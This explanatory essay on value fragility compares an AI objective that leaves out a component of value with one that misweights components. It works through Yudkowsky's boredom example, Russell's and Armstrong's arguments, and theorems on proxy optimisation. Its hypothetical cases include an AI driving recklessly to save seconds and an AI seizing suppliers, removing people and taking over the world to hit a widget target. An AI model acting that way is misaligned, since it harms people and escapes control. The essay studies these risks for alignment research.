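# Omitted components of value versus small numerical errors in a learned utility function

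## What does it mean to be slightly wrong about a value, and what does it mean to leave one out?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what a person prefers. AI safety researchers use them to describe what an artificial system acts to bring about, and worry that this will differ from what people want. A utility function learned from data will almost certainly be somewhat wrong, and so will one written by hand. It can include everything people care about but score some of it inaccurately, or it can leave out something they care about entirely.

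The difference between getting a value slightly wrong and leaving one out matters to a long-running argument about whether human value is fragile, meaning that a small mistake in specifying it would lead a powerful system to a future worth almost nothing. The best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks the dislike of repetition. It is a separate question whether a mind with every value, each slightly wrong, would do comparable damage.

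### The basic terms

Suppose a family wants to rent a flat and uses a website that ranks the listings. The true utility is the function that captures what people value, which here is how good each flat would be for the family to live in. The learned utility is an approximation of that function that a system acquires from data or design. Here it is the website's ranking score, perhaps based on which listings earlier visitors clicked. Components of value are the individual things people care about that true utility depends on, such as rent, commute, daylight and noise. The attainable outcomes are the flats on the market that the family can afford. The optimiser is whatever searches those outcomes for the highest learned utility, which here is a sort button and a family that signs for the top result. Value lost is the true utility of the best attainable flat minus the true utility of the flat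 they end up with.

A score that ranks flats for a family omits a component of value if it ignores noise, and a flat above a nightclub can then come first however loud the nightclub is. If the score includes everything the family cares about but treats a long commute as somewhat worse than the family does, it misweights the components, trading them off at the wrong rates.

Components are also called "attributes", "features" or "dimensions" in the literature, and the learned utility is often called a "proxy". Work on reinforcement learning uses the term "reward". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, defines a reward function as one that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. It assumes the true reward is too complex to codify, so the agent has to optimise a proxy, which a designer might infer from a model of people's choices. When language models are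 trained, the learned utility is commonly a reward model, a network that developers train on human judgements to score the language model's outputs.

Limits on what is attainable matter a good deal because they force trade-offs between attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of amounts, one for each attribute, and allows only lists whose total cost stays within a fixed limit. Cost rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one means less of another. The paper's example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out the other two. All four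 compete because users have limited attention and the screen has limited room.

Optimisers also differ in strength. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a process with adjustable power. At zero power it leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged. As power rises the expected score never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring attainable outcomes. One such process multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is the power, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two outcomes start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring outcome becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at k = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at k = 10. Because a stronger optimiser makes the highest-scoring outcomes much more likely, it matters much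 more whether the function is right about those outcomes.

Value lost, usually called regret in the technical literature, is the difference between the best attainable outcome and the actual one. It does not depend on how things stood before. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, distinguishes the two comparisons with an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and resources allow about 3.32 of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other. An optimiser whose function contains only happiness ends at 4.25 when 6.64 was attainable, a loss of more than a third. People who started with 3 of each are now worse off than before, and people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off, but the value lost is the same for both groups.

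### A hundred units and two errors

Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of resources to divide between the quality of people's experiences, which gets *a* units, and the variety of those experiences, which gets *b*. True utility is

√a + √b, where a + b = 100.

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit of variety adds a full point, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The best split is therefore 50/50, which is worth 2 × √50, or 14.14. The square roots are an assumption. Other forms of true utility, such as one that multiplies the components together, give different losses.

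Now suppose the learned utility has slightly wrong weights, 1.1 on quality and 0.9 on variety, where both should be 1. The optimiser maximises 1.1√a + 0.9√b. It moves units from variety to quality until one more unit would add the same to the score in either place, which happens when 1.1/√a equals 0.9/√b. The ratio of a to b is then (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.49, which gives a split of about 60/40. The 10% error in each weight therefore reduces true utility by 0.07, or about 0.5%, to 14.07.

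If the learned utility instead leaves out variety, the optimiser maximises √a alone. Every unit moved from variety to quality raises the score, so the optimiser puts all 100 units into quality and none into variety. True utility is then 10, which is 4.14, or 29%, below the attainable maximum.

Neth uses the term "subset proxy" for a learned utility that omits at least one component, such as √a. Cross and colleagues use "tradeoff proxy" for one like 1.1√a + 0.9√b, which rises with every component but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Even with accurate figures for both, the agent can still buy cheaper ingredients and serve more meals than the owners would like, because it gives satisfaction less weight than they do.

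That definition doesn't require the wrong rates to be close to the right ones. A proxy that gives variety a weight of 0.001 is still a tradeoff proxy, although few people would call that a small error. The two kinds also don't cover every mistake. Neth also mentions proxies that share no feature with true utility and only correlate with it, as when someone cares about one thing but tracks another that usually accompanies it.

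### The size of an error

To calculate the value lost, you need to know the true utility and which outcome the optimiser reaches. Researchers often want to measure error in the learned function itself, before it is optimised, and they commonly do this in two ways. Worst-case error is the largest gap between learned and true utility over all attainable outcomes. Average error is the typical gap over a given set of examples, usually the training data.

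The average error can be much smaller than the worst-case error, even in the 100-unit example. The function with weights 1.1 and 0.9 is exactly right at the equal split, where its two errors cancel, but it is off by 1 point when all 100 units go to one component. If every training example came from near the equal split, the average error on those examples would be close to zero, while the worst-case error over all splits would still be 1. The table gives the average over all possible splits, each counted equally.

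| Learned utility | Split chosen (quality/variety) | True utility there | Value lost | Worst-case error | Average error over all splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b (correct) | 50/50 | 14.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1√a + 0.9√b | about 60/40 | 14.07 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.39 |
| √a | 100/0 | 10 | 4.14 | 10 | 6.67 |

A theoretical result usually assumes that one of these measures is small, and it matters which. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a study of how systems learn rewards, states its bounds in terms of average squared error and contrasts them with earlier results that assume a small error everywhere. Cross and colleagues analyse a test of the average type. A learned function passes if it rarely differs from the true one by more than a set tolerance on outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A flat-ranking score could pass such a test by being right about 99 listings in 100 and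 badly wrong about a houseboat, an error that would matter only if the houseboat came top.

These errors are hard to compare because utility has no natural zero or unit, and adding the same amount to every score changes no decision. If the function that omits variety were √a + 5 instead of √a, its worst-case error would fall from 10 to 5, but the optimiser would still choose 100/0. One way to address this, which Cross and colleagues use in part of their work, is to rescale both functions so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. The percentages given above for the 100-unit example also depend on setting zero at a world with no quality and no variety.

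### Why the contrast matters

If value is fragile only when a component is missing, then a learner that captures every component roughly may be good enough. Katja Grace argues something like this in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She points out that the usual examples of fragility are ones where the written-down values "entirely exclude something", such as boredom or consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to say that it has nostrils. A modern machine-learning system does not learn faces from a written list, and what it produces is imperfect but mostly looks like a face. She guesses that values learned this way would still be off, but would destroy far less than values somebody tried to write down. One reader replied beneath the essay that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them, in which case getting every component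 roughly right would offer no protection.

An older result about prediction gives Grace's side some support. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) predicted faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Weights fitted to the data gave a correlation of 0.38 when checked on new cases, while equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings gave 0.19, though only 23 of the students could be included in that comparison. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out the variables that matter and bad at combining them, so crude weights do well once the right variables are included. But he was predicting outcomes for students who had already enrolled, whereas an optimiser would search every possible applicant for the highest score. A formula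 that ranks ordinary cases well can still misjudge the cases it scores highest.

People may also be worse at picking out what matters than Dawes supposed. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants in three studies to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. Participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. So people commonly leave things out when they write down their values. It is less clear that a system trained on people's judgements rather than their lists would make the same omissions.

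Some of the remaining questions are mathematical. Why would an optimiser take resources from something its objective omits instead of leaving it alone? How small must a numerical error be to be harmless, and by which measure? If the weight on variety can fall continuously from 0.9 to 0, is an omission just a very large misweighting? Since 29% is far from a total loss, what would have to be true of human values for one missing component to make the future worthless?

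The first remaining question is whether the case for fragility depends on omissions, or whether any large enough departure from human values would support it. The others are whether a system can miss something that the people it learned from plainly cared about, and what current reward models and language models leave out.

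## What does the boredom example claim?

The boredom example in *Value is Fragile* supports Yudkowsky's claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals." Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals, as when someone drops an old rule because a higher one overrides it.

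Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with. But he denies that one would appear by itself if whatever steers the future had inherited no human standard of what is worth having. He expects something dull instead, such as a universe covered in paperclips.

A mind could inherit nearly all human values and still make a worthless future. This is more surprising than a bad future made by a mind that cares only about paperclips, because that mind has inherited nothing from human values and few people would expect it to do well.

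### Three minds that each lack one thing

Yudkowsky imagines three such minds. The first lacks only the dislike of repetition. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach.

The second mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, referring to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like.

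The third mind cares about everything people care about except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this case. Consciousness still confuses him to some extent, so he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

The second mind's future is also repetitive, even though the mind feels it is constantly meeting new things. It may well want novelty, but the feeling of novelty satisfies it. Removing one component of value can therefore disable another, so it is hard to say exactly what a mind missing "just one" component would be like.

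Yudkowsky claims that value has more than one component whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He doesn't claim this about every component. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he writes, and then adds that more than one possible blow would. A critic therefore can't refute him by naming a human trait the future could do without.

In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he calls any such list a fool's errand. He says that losing just one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future", which is weaker than saying the future would be worthless. Even the weaker claim needs an argument for why losing one quality would remove so much more than a proportional share of the value.

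### What Yudkowsky means by boredom

People object to only some kinds of repetition. They don't want to get bored with breathing or with living under the same laws of physics every day. A scientist wouldn't want to get bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and start believing whatever she reads online. But most people would hate to play the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

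*In Praise of Boredom* explains the difference by the level of the activity. Very low-level activities, such as breathing, have so few variations that people can't avoid repeating them. Very high-level ones, such as thinking, allow an immense variety of particular thoughts. Boredom applies between these levels, to things like which game to play or which problem to work on. Roughly, an activity is novel if it can teach something that earlier insights didn't cover. A mind without boredom, in this sense, doesn't want a steady supply of mid-level novelty.

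This is Yudkowsky's account of how boredom should work in the long run, and he says the present emotion probably works differently. An early commenter on the essay doubted that it described the human concept at all. The commenter wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it as a sign of status. Another commenter replied that these people would find life unbearable if it came even a little close to the repetitiveness of a video game. The example depends only on this weaker claim; a person can enjoy the same job for thirty years and still object to repeating a single day forever.

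Yudkowsky also discusses aliens who do get bored, but by different things. If a new shade of pixel were enough to keep them interested, humans would see most of their civilisation as repetitive. If they were much more easily bored than humans, their civilisation would look needlessly chaotic, and they would never play one game long enough to get good at it. If their boredom were close enough to the human kind, the two species might enjoy visiting each other.

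All of these aliens have boredom, but they differ from humans in what they count as the same. Their civilisations can range from one worth visiting to one almost as monotonous as the first mind's. So Yudkowsky had already considered a value that is present but wrong by some amount, although the example in *Value is Fragile* removes the value completely.

### Exploring without getting bored

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system need not get bored, even though a system that never tries anything new will miss better options. He distinguishes terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else. Evolution may have given people boredom because it made them explore, but people now want novelty for itself, just as they enjoy sex when using contraception. An agent that wants novelty only as a means will stop seeking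 it once it no longer helps the agent get what it wants.

The standard model of this choice is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several levers with unknown payout rates and has a limited number of pulls. The player explores by pulling levers to learn their rates, and exploits by pulling the lever that looks best so far.

Suppose one lever gives a point on 60% of pulls and another on 40%. The player knows that the rates differ by 20 percentage points, but not which lever is better. A simple plan is to pull each lever *m* times and then stick with whichever has given more points. The chance that the worse lever has given at least as many points as the better one by then is at most 0.96^m, which is 13% after 50 pulls of each lever, 1.7% after 100 and 0.03% after 200.

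Each pull of the worse lever costs 0.2 points on average. If the player has *N* pulls in total, the expected loss is therefore at most

0.2m + 0.2N × 0.96^m.

The first term is the cost of trying the worse lever *m* times. The second covers the risk of choosing it and being stuck with it for the rest of the game. Choosing *m* to make the sum as small as possible gives these figures:

| Total pulls | Exploratory pulls, both levers | Share of the game |
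|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 520 | 0.05% |
| 100,000,000 | 746 | 0.0007% |

Making the game a hundred times longer adds only about 226 exploratory pulls, because each extra pull cuts the risk of a wrong choice by a constant proportion. Exploration therefore grows with the logarithm of the total number of pulls. A player who doesn't know the size of the gap can't fix *m* in advance and has to keep going back to the other lever from time to time. But a standard result in bandit theory is that, if the payout rates never change, the best strategies still need to pull the worse levers only a logarithmic number of times, so the share of time they spend exploring tends to zero.

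In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to follow the same pattern. At first it puts a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the search yields less, it spends less time thinking and more time making paperclips by the best method it has found.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a more colourful version. In an entry called *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy, a billionth of what it controls, to try every plausible cheesecake once, until further improvements are infinitesimal. It would then turn the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it found and eat that one until the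 end of time.

### Would any capable mind get bored?

Several people have objected that boredom is useful to almost any capable mind, so it would arise even if nobody built it in. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* called it a universal instrumental value. Any efficient searcher avoids returning to the same region of a large, mostly unexplored space, and on this view Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser repeats itself only because it has nothing left to search. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argued in Scientific American in 2020 that future autonomous AI will probably experience something like human boredom. His book chapter *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis* treats boredom as a functional state, which is roughly a state defined by what it does. If so, a machine might have boredom without feeling it as people do, provided something in the machine did the same job.

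Some versions of the objection appeal to search methods. The blog post *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom to simulated annealing, an algorithm that sometimes makes a "wrong" move on purpose to escape a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but worse than some solution further away. Other commenters point to Lévy flights, a search pattern of many short moves and occasional long jumps, which can be an efficient way to find scattered targets. These are good reasons to expect a capable mind to move around while it is searching, but not to expect it to keep moving once it has found what it wanted. Simulated annealing normally makes fewer bad moves as the search goes on, and eventually settles.

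Changing environments are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's account. Suppose someone resets the levers every 10,000 pulls, keeping the 20-point gap but giving the player no clue which lever is now better. The player faces a new problem after each reset, and under the same plan explores on about 2.9% of pulls however long the game lasts. One commenter on *Against Against Boredom* gave the example of dinosaurs, which had adapted well to conditions that then changed.

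Competition can have the same effect, because rivals keep changing the conditions. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that a mind without our dislike of repetition would fail to thrive and be eliminated. He answers that human boredom is one algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He thinks most possible utility maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and spend most of their time on the best option found so far.

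That answer doesn't say what happens if efficient exploration never tapers off. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* responds more directly to the objection that a mind without boredom would lose to its competitors. It argues that the objection wrongly assumes a mind must either enjoy discovery or never look for anything new. A mind can also estimate how useful information would be, including the chance that it will turn out useful for some unforeseen reason, and investigate when the estimate is high enough. Such a mind would explore as much as its situation required, so competitors who enjoyed novelty would have no obvious advantage. The paper compares adding a feeling of curiosity to this mind with taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, when you already open them whenever you need to get into the car.

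So Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in a world that stays the same, where the agent has no serious rivals and the search takes little of the available time. His critics' argument is stronger where conditions keep changing, rivals keep adapting, or there are so many options that the search would take most of the available time. In a game with 10,000 levers and 10,000 pulls, for example, trying each lever once would use every pull.

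Even in a changing world, though, the player in the bandit example repeats the best-known lever on about 97% of pulls. A mind can also explore new methods without varying what it values. A paperclip maximiser at war would keep inventing new weapons and factories, but it would have no reason to vary the paperclips. Similarly, the first of Yudkowsky's minds might need new methods to defend its territory while it kept filling that territory with the same experience. Rivals would force it to vary the experience only if they changed which experience it liked best. The critics' case is stronger if the competition never ends and takes up nearly all resources, because most of what happens in the universe would then be varied activity. It is unclear whether people would find that activity worth having.

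*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* also concedes that training could produce something like boredom without anyone intending it. Large language models might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and a system rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that the result would match human boredom. A poor match might not help much, as shown by the aliens who are content with a new shade of pixel.

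### What the example assumes

The first mind has no boredom at all, rather than a weak dislike of repetition that its other values outweigh or a strange idea of what counts as the same thing. Katja Grace's complaint about the usual examples therefore applies to this one.

In his thought experiment, Yudkowsky assumes the mind's other values are exactly right, so any fault in the resulting future must come from the missing value. A real system would presumably have other errors too. Those errors might change which experience it chose to repeat, or stop it from settling on one.

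The mind also has no practical limits. It has found its best experience and can use all the time and matter within its reach to replay it. A mind with one free evening might choose the same experience and do no harm, since it would have no time to repeat it. The world has to stay stable as well, or the mind would have to keep exploring.

Finally, nobody corrects the mind later. Yudkowsky writes that once human values have lost their physical representation, there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back". The mind won't correct itself either, because by its own standards nothing has gone wrong. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another entry in the book's supplement, makes the same point about an AI that makes titanium cubes. The AI isn't trying to work out how to have fun and getting the answer wrong. If people were still around and able to change the mind's goals, they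 could object after the first few thousand repetitions.

Yudkowsky stipulates the omission by asking the reader to imagine a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. His evolutionary story explains how humans came to have boredom, but not how a mind could acquire every other human value without it. It is hard to see how a system that learned from people could miss boredom while getting everything else right, since people show their dislike of repetition whenever they change the channel or ask for a different bedtime story.

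## Why does an optimiser push a variable that its objective ignores to an extreme?

In the 100-unit example, the optimiser that maximises √a allocates nothing to variety, although its objective doesn't penalise variety. *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes this pattern: a system that chooses the values of n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food turned to gold too.

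Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, ran the piece in November 2014. It was a reply to *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) compared the idea of machines taking over the world to a religious belief.

Russell wrote that an optimiser will "often" push variables that its objective ignores to extremes. This doesn't always happen, because an ignored variable moves only if something links it to the variables in the objective, and some links don't push it to an extreme.

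### A fast trip to the airport

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates Russell's remark with an AI that directs a car. The passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, but doesn't mention a maximum speed, traffic rules or the survival of everyone involved.

A 30 km trip takes 30 minutes at 60 km/h and 6 minutes at 300 km/h. Each further increase in speed saves less time, so going from 299 to 300 km/h saves only about 1.2 seconds. A car at 300 km/h would also crash with 25 times the energy it has at 60 km/h, and a human driver would stop accelerating long before that because of the danger. But if the objective includes only travel time, saving 1.2 seconds still raises the score slightly and the danger doesn't lower it, so the AI selects the highest speed available.

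In the 100-unit example, a shared resource links variety to quality, so the optimiser cuts variety to free units for quality. In the airport case, the link is a side effect. The AI chooses a high speed to save time, and high speeds also make crashes worse.

The volume of the car radio has neither kind of link to the arrival time, so it will probably stay where the passenger left it. Many optimisers start from the current state and change only what improves the score. The process that Cross and colleagues describe changes probabilities only according to score, so it would leave the probability of each volume unchanged, however powerful it became. A planner that chose at random among equally fast trips could still turn the radio up to full, because every volume gets the same score.

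A strong optimiser can push an ignored variable to an extreme through even a very weak link, though. Suppose the score is x, so the objective ignores y. Before any optimisation, the two jointly follow a bell curve, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.1, which most people would never notice. The same process at power k raises the average of x by k and lowers the average of y by 0.1k. At k = 1, the average of y falls by a tenth of a standard deviation. At k = 50, it falls by five standard deviations, and before optimisation a value that low would have come up less than once in a million tries. This assumes that the correlation still holds at values nobody has seen before, which it may not. Fewer variables can therefore be safely treated as unlinked as the optimiser gets stronger.

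Some links push a variable to a middling value. Suppose you work out the best score the optimiser could reach at each level of the ignored variable. If the best score is always the same, the optimiser has no reason to move the variable. If it keeps rising towards one end of the range, the variable goes to that end, as speed does in the airport case. If it peaks somewhere in the middle, the variable stops there. A car whose objective counts only fuel would choose a moderate speed, because most cars burn more fuel per kilometre when they go very slowly or very fast. The trip happens to be fairly safe, although this objective also leaves out speed and safety.

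Some links even help. The car that saves fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, whether or not anyone thought to ask for that.

### Ordinary conditions and ordinary targets

Armstrong has written two analyses of Russell's remark. The first, which includes the airport example, distinguishes stated objectives, such as a short trip, from unstated ones, such as keeping the passengers alive. He points out that the unstated objectives are typically more important. People leave them out because they're complicated or don't come to mind, just as nobody tells a taxi driver to arrive without killing anyone.

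Armstrong gives two reasons why leaving objectives out usually does no harm. Some unstated objectives are correlated with the stated ones. A person with a beating heart is usually alive and reasonably well, so a hospital that aimed only at beating hearts would do a lot of good, at least until it found an easy way to keep hearts beating in patients who would never wake up. Other unstated objectives hardly vary in ordinary conditions. An AI might have seen thousands of drives to the airport, none of which involved the driver killing the passengers.

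Armstrong expects both protections to weaken as the optimisation gets more extreme and the situation less typical. One response is to limit the AI's impact so that conditions stay ordinary. Ideally, he would like an AI that infers the unstated objectives from people's behaviour, although it couldn't learn to value survival from trips on which survival was never at stake.

In his second analysis, he asks whether extremes still follow if the variables in the objective need only take plausible values. His example is an AI that can make 10 widgets by the conventional method, 15 by an efficient one, 30 with new inventions, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10^60 by taking over the world and rebuilding the universe to make widgets. The AI will choose the takeover if its objective is to make as many widgets as possible, but if the objective is to make exactly 15, the efficient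 method seems to be enough.

But production varies by chance. Suppose the AI loses points for the square of its distance from 15, so that its score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)².

The AI can bring the second term to zero by making production average 15, but the first term still rewards it for making production more predictable. With a standard deviation of 2, the expected score is −4, and cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the score to −0.01. The AI could do that by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing any people who might interfere. The number of widgets stays ordinary, but the AI gains from controlling more of the world to make the variance extremely small.

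Armstrong's argument depends on an objective whose score can always improve a little. Suppose the objective instead gave full marks to any plan with at least a 95% chance of making between 20 and 30 widgets. An ordinary factory could get full marks, so taking more control wouldn't raise the score, though the objective wouldn't rule out a takeover.

### When the loss has no limit

An AI that drives too fast or seizes its suppliers makes the world worse by some amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied when leaving something we value out of an AI's objective makes the world worse without limit.

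In their model, a limit on total cost forces trade-offs between attributes. True utility rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a lower bound. A state of the world is feasible if it satisfies the cost limit and the lower bounds. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each of the others. The optimiser then moves the world through feasible states, by a route the model doesn't specify, until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy if it has no maximum.

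The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles at some final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its lower bound there. If one of them were still above its lower bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

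The theorem strengthens Russell's remark from "often" to "always". It can do so because the model assumes that increasing any attribute uses more resources, so reducing any one frees resources for the others. The model doesn't cover an attribute like the radio's volume, which takes no resources from the trip.

In their content recommendation service, true utility is the sum of four attributes (revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best feasible state is 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the service starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these two rise together, and diversity and well-being fall together once the spare resources run out, true utility climbs to 20, then falls to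 about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Someone who saw only the initial rise might think the proxy was working well.

In that example the loss is limited, because no attribute can fall below zero. Neth's example, where true utility is happiness plus beauty, shows what can happen if the lower bound is lower. The limit on resources is

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

The optimiser counts only happiness, as before, but suppose beauty can now go negative and become ugliness.

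| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by about 0.07. Lowering it by another 90 units raises happiness by less than 0.001. The optimiser makes both changes because each still raises the proxy slightly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for losses of this kind. For every level of true utility, however low, the set of states that are worth at least that much and whose cost is within the limit must be compact when the lower bounds are ignored. A compact set includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually either exceeds the cost limit or falls below the given level of utility.

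If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will bring true utility down to any given level or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far it must be able to fall depends on the level and the proxy. In the example above, beauty must be able to fall to about −100 for true utility to drop below −95.

The proof starts from the state in the set with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set is compact. Lowering an omitted attribute a little further frees resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. If the lower bound allows this, the new state is feasible and scores higher than anything in the set. An optimiser that gets close enough to the highest possible score must therefore leave the set, and true utility then falls below the chosen level.

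The theorem also works in reverse. If the set isn't compact at some level, then at least one proxy that leaves something out can still reach its highest score, or keep rising forever, while true utility repeatedly returns to that level or above. Neth gives a case in which true utility is x + 2y and resources limit x + y to 5. An optimiser that counts only y moves all the resources from x to y, but each unit moved loses 1 unit of true utility and gains 2, so people should be happy for it to continue.

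Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler set of conditions that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. The conditions are that each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends towards zero as the attribute increases, that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the cost of an extra unit never falls below some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns therefore help to make the damage unlimited, because the gains from the attributes that the objective counts keep shrinking while the losses from the ones it ignores don't.

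The second theorem applies most naturally to attributes that can keep getting worse without limit. Pain is one example, so an optimiser whose objective omits well-being could keep making the world worse. Variety seems different, because nothing is more monotonous than repeating the same experience forever. If variety can't fall below zero, omitting it from the objective doesn't cause an unlimited loss in this way, although it could still make the future worthless for some other reason.

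### Neth's two conditions

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong.

The condition is too weak to guarantee that things will get worse. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, but if beauty can't go below zero, people who start with 2 of each still end up slightly better off. The theorem shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and in a particular case they may not be.

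The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value. If no state can be worth less than zero, the set that must be compact contains every state whose cost is within the limit. That set is unbounded, because the condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds. Neth's example replaces true utility with 1/(1 + e^−(happiness + beauty)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so the best state and the one the optimiser reaches don't change, but compactness no longer holds. Neth also thinks bounded functions should be taken seriously, because unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

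The second objection is fair if the question is why proxies do harm at all. It is a weaker objection to the theorem, which is about unlimited losses, because those can't happen if utility has a lowest value. In the bounded version of the example, the optimiser ends at 0.986 when 0.999 was attainable. We can't tell from the ranking of states alone whether that is a disaster, because it depends on what the numbers mean.

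Neth proposes two other conditions. He calls the first Minimal Balance:

- In every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.

By the first theorem, the optimiser pushes every omitted attribute to its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance it always loses some value relative to the best feasible state. Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A proxy represents only some of the people, and a good bargain would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

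Minimal Balance can fail even when compactness holds. Neth changes the example so that one attribute requires far more resources per unit than before and the other is worth twice as much per unit. The best feasible state then contains none of the first attribute, so omitting it from the proxy loses no value. Similarly, a ranking score that ignores sea views does no harm to a family who would have to give up too much space to get one.

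The second condition, Actual Balance, compares the result with how things are now:

- At least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than today.

If Actual Balance holds, the optimiser eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. Someone with 3 each of happiness and beauty satisfies it, because 6 is more than the 4.25 attainable with no beauty. Someone with 2 of each doesn't. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by its number of publications. At first the department does more research, but later it saves time by publishing variations on the same paper. If its papers had some significance at the start, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it, Actual Balance holds and the department ends up worse off than it began.

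Neth's conditions also assume less about utility than Compactness, which depends on the actual numbers, up to a choice of zero and unit. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance needs only the states at the top of that ranking. People who doubt that the value of a whole society can be expressed as a number could still accept either condition.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it amounts to saying that the state the optimiser will reach is worse than the present one. But it's useful to check it by asking, for each attribute that a proxy leaves out, whether people would accept as little of it as possible in return for as much as possible of everything else. They clearly wouldn't accept this for safety in the airport case, though they might for many smaller things.

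Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. The model doesn't show how quickly an omitted attribute falls, or whether true utility rises for a year or a century first.

### Freezing the rest or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and then combine them. One is to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. If the optimiser can't change those attributes, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. In the recommendation example, freezing diversity and well-being at 6 each lets revenue and engagement rise to about 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5, compared with 14.1 for the fixed proxy.

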